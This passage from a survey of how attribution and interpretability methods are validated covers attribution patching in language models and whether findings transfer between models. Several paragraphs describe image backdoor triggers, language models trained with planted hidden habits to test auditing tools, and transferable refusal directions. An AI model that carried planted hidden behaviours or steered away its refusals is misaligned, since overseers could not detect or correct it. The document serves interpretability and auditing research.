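SMERF guards against this by including every combination of objects that the rule can label and checking the network's accuracy on each. Comparing two kinds of image that differ in only one object shows whether that object changes the prediction. Accuracy was 100% on every kind of image with the simple rules. With the complex rules, it was at least 95% on all but three kinds and never below 90%. The networks therefore followed the complex rules slightly less closely, which may explain a little of the drop in attribution scores.

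The backdoor benchmark allows a more direct check, because each triggered image has a copy without the trigger. Networks trained with a blended watermark in a tenth of their images assigned at least 98.7% of triggered test images to the target class, compared with less than 1% for networks without the backdoor. Since the two versions of an image differ only in the trigger, the trigger must have caused the change in classification. The network might still respond to only part of the watermark, in which case a faithful map would leave out the rest and receive a lower score.

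Clark and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their Tetris shapes. In the linear problem, a network can classify an image by checking only for the T, since an image without a T must contain an L. They consider a map that highlights only some of the shapes' pixels just as correct as one that highlights them all, and the share of attribution on the shapes does not penalise such a map. Their accuracy requirement was also looser, at 80%.

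In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) rely on near-perfect accuracy to establish which part of the image their networks use. They study class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. Their images show a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test images use backgrounds that the networks have not seen. A network that looked only at the background could be right only about one time in six. All four networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes.

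This is stronger evidence than the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, where a bird species may always appear in front of trees. But it doesn't show which part of the shape the network used. A network could distinguish a filled square from an empty one by the middle alone, while the ground truth covers more of the shape. The network could also use nearby background pixels as suppressor variables, to help determine the shape's colour or contrast, but Domeniconi and colleagues count any attribution to the background as an error.

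### Do rankings of methods carry over?

If explanation methods rank in the same order on the test network and the target, a tester can choose the best one even if their exact scores differ between the two networks.

Hesse and colleagues found that the ranking of explanation methods was fairly stable across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, although the scores differed widely. The top method was less stable. Grad-CAM and a close variant tended to do best on networks with higher scores, and Integrated Gradients with a random-pixel baseline on those with lower scores. They suggest that looking at the last layer may be enough for a simpler network, while a more complicated one requires a method that uses every layer. A tester who used only an easily explained network might therefore choose Grad-CAM for a deep network on which Integrated Gradients works better.

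*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found less support for applying one network's ranking to another. It compared ResNet-50 with seven vision models, including transformers and hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks. The rankings agreed better than chance, but the confidence interval for their agreement was only 0.21 to 0.48, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, one of the models most different from it. The study covers a wider range of architectures than the three Hesse and colleagues compared, which may explain part of the difference in results. A ranking from one network is evidently safer to apply to a similar network than to one with a very different design.

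The dataset can change the ranking too. Hesse and colleagues also scored the methods on the artificial birds of FunnyBirds, by deleting body parts instead of square patches. The best baseline for Integrated Gradients was different:

| Baseline for Integrated Gradients | ImageNet photographs | Artificial birds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.196 | 0.587 |
| Random pixels | 0.255 | 0.562 |

The rankings in the two columns can be compared directly, though the scores can't. Someone who chose a baseline using the birds would have picked the worse one for the photographs. Across the 19 general-purpose methods scored on both datasets, the rank correlation is about 0.67. The plain gradient, for example, ranked eighth on the photographs and fifteenth on the birds.

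The backdoor benchmark has similar reversals. Gradient-based methods did best on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and versions of Integrated Gradients did best on traffic signs. Yang and colleagues also found that taking absolute values consistently improved the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, but that the benefit for Integrated Gradients depended on the dataset. In the single-deletion test on ImageNet, absolute values made Integrated Gradients worse, lowering its score from 0.196 to 0.111 with a zero baseline. A tester may therefore need to choose these settings again for each new dataset.

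The choice of explanation method can also change which predictions seem easiest to explain. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) measured the stability of explanations for several lung conditions, keeping the architecture and training procedure the same. With one method, the scores were 0.775 for tuberculosis, 0.774 for pneumonia and 0.767 for opacity. With another, they were 0.688, 0.606 and 0.725 respectively, so opacity went from the lowest score of the three to the highest.

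## Gradient estimates inside language models, small and large

Researchers who study language models also use gradients to estimate what matters, but they often score a network's internal components instead of its inputs. They can measure exactly how replacing one component affects a network of any size. This lets them check gradient scores against a known answer without relying on a simple network, though the measurements take a great deal of computation on a large one.

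### Activation patching and attribution patching

A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The models in this section are transformers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small fully connected network called an MLP. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer.

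Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be followed by "Mary". A contrasting prompt swaps the names. To test an attention head, they run the model on one prompt but give that head the activation it had on the other. If the probability of the correct name changes sharply, the head helps identify it.

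Let a be the component's activation, δ the difference between its values on the two prompts, and M a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the correct word. The exact effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Measuring it takes a separate run for every component and every prompt. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a cheaper linear approximation, attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from a single backward pass:

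estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

Attribution patching works like Gradient×Input for an internal activation, except that the comparison is with its value on another prompt instead of zero. The error of the estimate is

Δ − ∇M(a) · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, which describes how the gradient changes, and Φ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of δ.

For example, suppose M(a) = 2a − a² and the patch raises a from 0 to 1. The exact effect is 1, but the gradient at 0 is 2, so the estimate is 2. The second derivative is −2, so the second-order term is −1, and adding it gives the exact effect. If the patch instead lowers a from 1 to 0, the gradient at the start is 0, so the estimate is 0 although the output falls by 1, which is an example of saturation at an internal component.

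The exact effect depends on the contrasting prompt and on the choice of M, and it describes one component at a time. Like deleting single patches of an image, it can miss a component that has a backup.

### Errors by model and task

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with activation patching on models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Besides name identification, they used factual recall and a task in which the model reads the year a war began, such as 1742, and completes the sentence with a later year. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

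| Model | Layers | Name identification | Later year | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 12 | 18.07% | 44.06% | |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22.34% | 35.68% | 68.65% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 14.80% | | 41.57% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 16.53% | 7.41% | 51.71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 19.78% | 19.51% | 53.19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | | | 60.82% |

Llama has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but nearly the same error on name identification, and Pythia-410M has the largest error on that task. The error depends much more on the task than on model size. In each of the four models tested on both name identification and factual recall, the error on factual recall is about three times as large. On the later-year task, the two smallest models have the largest errors, although Gemma's 7.41% is hard to compare because its tokeniser splits two-digit numbers.

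Comparisons across model families mix the effects of size with those of design and training. Within the Gemma family, the error on factual recall rose from 51.71% at 2 billion parameters to 60.82% at 9 billion. Within the Pythia family, the median error for MLP neurons, patched before their activation function, was 35.2% at 410 million parameters and 35.4% at 2.8 billion. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

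One reason for the difference between tasks is the size of the change. The name-identification prompts swap two names, while the other tasks replace a token with a random one, which can disturb the activations more. Doubling δ doubles the estimate but quadruples the leading error term. In the example above, raising a from 0 to 0.5 gives an estimate of 1 and an exact effect of 0.75, so the error is a quarter of the estimate instead of half. Size can't fully explain the difference, though, because the later-year task also uses random tokens and Llama's error there is much lower than on factual recall.

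Something other than curvature may cause part of the error on factual recall. Integrated Gradients, applied along the path between a head's two activations, should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but with ten steps it lowered Pythia-410M's error only from 68.65% to 63.91%. A method that adds the second-order term in five small steps reached 64.41%. The two methods' errors were also within about 0.1 points of each other on the other two models, at roughly 32% on Qwen and 41% on Gemma-2-2B.

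If two methods agree with each other but not with the measured effect, the remaining gap probably has another cause, such as the estimates using a different activation from the one the experiment replaces. Pythia-410M shows the same pattern on name identification, where Integrated Gradients had an error of 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35.

### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component. They compared the curvature of the whole network's output with that of the component's own activation function. The network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). If Zhang and Wang are right, a tester can't predict the error by studying a component in isolation, which favours testing on the full model.

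For attention heads, the conclusion is hard to avoid, because the patched activation has no activation function of its own and any curvature must come later. For MLP neurons, it is less secure. If a neuron turns z into f(z), and the output is M(f(z)), then the second derivative with respect to z is

M′ · f″(z) + M″ · f′(z)²

The local value f″(z) leaves out M′, the neuron's influence on the output, so it would differ from the network-level value even if every later layer were linear.

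Other results from the same study suggest that a neuron's own activation function does affect the error. Only that function separates the two patching points, yet in Pythia-410M the median error was 35.2% for neurons patched before it and 4.3% for neurons patched after it.

Adding the second-order term corrects much of the error on name identification. It requires one more backward pass and takes a little under three times as long as attribution patching. A single correction lowered the error from 18.07% to 12.00% on GPT-2 and from 19.78% to 8.42% on Llama-3.1-8B. Spreading the correction over five steps lowered these errors further, to 2.97% and 3.54%. The correction failed worst on Pythia-410M, one of the smallest models, where a single correction raised the error to 47.48% because the change in activation was too large for the formula. Using five steps brought that error down to 18.03%.

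An error of this kind can hide an important component. One head in GPT-2's fifth layer detects repeated words and has the seventh-largest true effect on name identification, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The single correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

### The price of scale

A thorough comparison becomes impractical on a large model. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so applying Integrated Gradients to each head with ten steps takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. GPT-2 has 144 heads and needs only 1,440. Zhang and Wang estimate that one task on Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days, so they compared their correction with Integrated Gradients only on models of up to about 2 billion parameters.

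Exact activation patching needs only one forward pass per head, so Integrated Gradients takes more computation here than the exact method it approximates. Moving all the components along their paths together takes only one pass per step, but this mixes their effects, so the result no longer estimates the effect of patching each component separately.

The single second-order correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the larger models. Some methods are therefore practical to test only on small networks, regardless of how well those networks represent larger ones.

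### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the structure of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. The method, relevance patching (RelP), treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant. For example, the activation function GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), a number between 0 and 1, and RelP holds Φ(x) fixed.

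When x falls from 2 to 0, GELU's output falls by 1.95. The gradient at 2 is 1.085, which predicts a fall of 2.17. RelP uses Φ(2) = 0.977 instead, which correctly predicts 1.95. RelP is exact here because the input goes to zero, and a change to another value would leave some error.

The method keeps both positive and negative contributions in linear layers, so it is not subject to the collapse that Sixt and colleagues proved for rules that pass back only positive contributions.

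The table gives the correlation between estimated and exact effects over 100 name-identification prompts, for attribution patching and, in brackets, for RelP. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 (0.97) | 0.98 (0.96) | 0.20 (0.99) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 (0.88) | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.55 (0.99) |
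| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 (0.85) | 0.46 (0.97) | 0.01 (0.96) |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 (0.90) | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.51 (0.97) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 (0.87) | 0.88 (0.90) | 0.50 (0.95) |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 (0.92) | 0.93 (0.97) | 0.72 (0.98) |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 (0.55) | 0.40 (0.57) | 0.47 (0.62) |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 (0.77) | 0.94 (0.96) | 0.91 (0.95) |

These results are stronger evidence that model size matters. In all three families with more than one model, attribution patching was less accurate for attention outputs in larger models. Accuracy fell steeply from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-2 Large and from Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-7B. RelP, which replaces the gradient, also did worst on Qwen2-7B, so it did not remove the problem.

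Size is only part of the explanation, because Gemma2-2B has more parameters than GPT-2 Large but a correlation of 0.94 for attention outputs. Attribution patching also failed on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Small, the second-smallest model in the table, so a tester could have found that weakness without a large network. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues point to the model's first MLP, where earlier work had found linear estimates unstable.

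This does not necessarily conflict with the flat errors that Zhang and Wang found on name identification. They scored individual heads, while the RelP correlations are for the output of a whole attention layer, which can change more when patched. The studies also used different output measures and mostly different models.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with Integrated Gradients only on Pythia-70M, the smallest of their eight models. They looked for groups of internal features that make a verb agree with its subject. The two methods found groups that explained the model's behaviour about equally well, but RelP did not need the ten integration steps that Integrated Gradients used.

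### Correcting from a few exact measurements

Another way to improve the estimates is to measure some of their errors on the target model. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) presents such a method. Because many components' errors have the same sign on a given prompt, the method measures a small, representative sample of components exactly and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. If five sampled estimates are too low by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30, it adds 0.03 to the rest. It uses the median because a single large error can distort the mean, which is 0.084 in this example.

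The rest of the computing time goes to exact measurements of the components with the largest estimated effects. The table shows how much this lowered the average error for MLP neurons, compared with using the same computing time on the largest estimates alone.

| Model | Name identification | Factual recall | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
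| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The benefit did not steadily grow or shrink with model size. On Qwen3-32B, the method measured 256 neurons per layer, about 1% of them. Reaching the same accuracy by checking only the largest estimates would have taken 5.9 to 14.7 times as long. These figures measure the value of the correction, so they don't show whether attribution patching itself gets worse in larger models.

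The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from the components with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings. A related version learns each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts of the same task and uses it to correct the head's average effect. On factual recall, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but on name identification, it increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the correction was biased because they had measured mainly heads with large estimates.

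An error pattern found on one set of prompts may therefore not hold on another, even within the same model. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a pattern found in a small model also holds in a large one.

### Transformers with known programs

Compiled transformers are the language-model counterpart of handcrafted networks. A researcher writes a short program, such as one that counts brackets, and a compiler called Tracr translates it into transformer weights, so the role of each component is known in advance.

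The weakness of trained networks as test beds is that they may solve a task in a way nobody would have programmed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A small transformer learned to do it with Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A compiled network would probably have contained a simpler program.

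Developers train semi-synthetic transformers, such as those in the benchmark InterpBench, so that swapping internal activations has the effects expected from a known program. The correct explanation is still known, and the weights are closer to those of an ordinary trained network. But this training may also make the network tidier than one trained without the constraint.

McCann (2026) planned to use a compiled transformer as a reference in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, but the compiler, Tracr, was unavailable. McCann also objected that a compiled program contains what its author wrote and not what the trained model does. McCann instead used a trained network small enough to analyse in full and labelled the roles of its parts.

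### When the gradient vanishes at convergence

McCann's network has two layers and 104,448 parameters. It reads sequences of three kinds of brackets and outputs the current bracket, the nesting depth and whether the sequence is valid so far. McCann replaced the activation of each of ten components with its average, measured the change in loss, and compared that change with the estimate from attribution patching.

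Across five networks trained from different random seeds, the correlations were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585. Three are negative, so attribution patching tended to rank the components in the wrong order in those networks. But with only ten components, unrelated numbers often have correlations of 0.3 or more in either direction, and the average of the five is −0.07. The estimates may therefore be uninformative rather than reversed.

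McCann attributes the poor estimates to convergence. A fully trained network has a loss close to its minimum, where the gradient is tiny and mostly noise. Suppose the loss is (a − 1)², where a is a component's activation, and a is 1.01. The gradient is then 0.02. Replacing the activation with 0 changes a by −1.01, so the estimated change in loss is about −0.02, a slight improvement. The loss actually rises by almost 1. If the activation were 0.99 instead, the estimate would be slightly positive, so the sign of the estimate depends on noise.

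The explanation fits the bracket networks, which answer almost every question correctly and can hardly improve. It fits less well for Pythia-70M, which predicts ordinary text and makes many mistakes. McCann found a correlation of 0.05 there, but the comparison covers only six layers and eight short texts. On name identification, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 for the attention outputs of a model with the same design. They measured the difference between two logits, which need not flatten out when the model is right. Attribution patching can therefore look excellent or useless on networks of the same size, depending on the task, component and output measure.

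Integrated Gradients with 32 steps had correlations above 0.9995 on the bracket networks and 0.98 on Pythia-70M. As McCann acknowledges, completeness guarantees this agreement apart from rounding, so the result mainly checks the arithmetic. Given that guarantee, the large errors that remained after Integrated Gradients on factual recall look more like a problem with that test.

### Do findings carry over between networks?

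McCann also tested whether component effects carry over between networks of the same design. The four other bracket networks used the first one's input and output weights, and McCann aligned their internal parts with the first one's as closely as possible. Effects measured in the first network correlated with those in the others at only 0.52 to 0.69, so a retrained copy is an imperfect substitute even for a network this small.

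Much of the difference between copies is a rotation of their internal coordinates. If one network stores a feature along (1, 0) and another stores it along (0, 1), a tool that reads the first coordinate fails on the second network unless that network's activations are rotated by 90 degrees. McCann tested this on nine independently trained Pythia-70M models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. An autoencoder trained on one model mostly failed on the others. After a rotation fitted on a single batch of activations, it reconstructed 85% to 99% of the variance in their activations. Autoencoders don't rely on the gradient of a model's output, so this doesn't show that gradient estimates carry over.

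Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, kept the size of the network nearly fixed and varied its training. They used seven training methods to build 61 language models with about 1 billion parameters, each with a planted habit, such as mentioning submarines whenever a military subject came up. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, and tested whether interpretability tools could uncover it.

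They used four main tools:

- activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations
- activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations and examines the resulting text
- the logit lens, which translates internal activations into likely words
- the Jacobian lens, which adjusts the logit lens for changes in representation between layers

Only the Jacobian lens appears to be gradient-based, since a Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. None of the four produces an attribution map.

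The training method made a large difference to how easily the habit could be found. Activation oracles identified it 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Mixing the habit into the model's original training usually made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance probably doesn't explain these gaps. The ranking of training methods often changed with the habit, the tool and the base model. A test model that matches the target model's size but is trained differently could therefore give a misleading result.

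In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) offer more encouraging evidence. They transferred three tools between 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters: a direction that makes a model refuse requests, a direction that picks out correct answers, and a probe for positive or negative sentiment. All three come from differences between average activations, so none is gradient-based.

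To transfer a tool from one model to another, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map between their activations. They then measured recovery, which is the transferred tool's effect as a percentage of the effect of the target model's own tool. For example, if the target's own direction raises refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 80%, and the transferred direction raises them from 0% to 43%, the recovery is 54%.

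That was the average for refusal when they fitted the map on ordinary questions. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised it to 102%, so the transferred direction worked slightly better than the target model's own. A map fitted only on mathematics problems recovered 2%, and random directions recovered at most 1%. With suitable prompts, the difference in size between models hardly mattered. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 101% of the effect in a 70-billion-parameter one, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%.

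Small and large models therefore seem to represent some concepts in corresponding ways, which supports using a small model to find such a direction. But Armstrong and colleagues did not test circuits, the groups of components that attribution patching helps identify. Corresponding directions also don't imply similar gradients, because each gradient depends on everything the later layers do with the direction.
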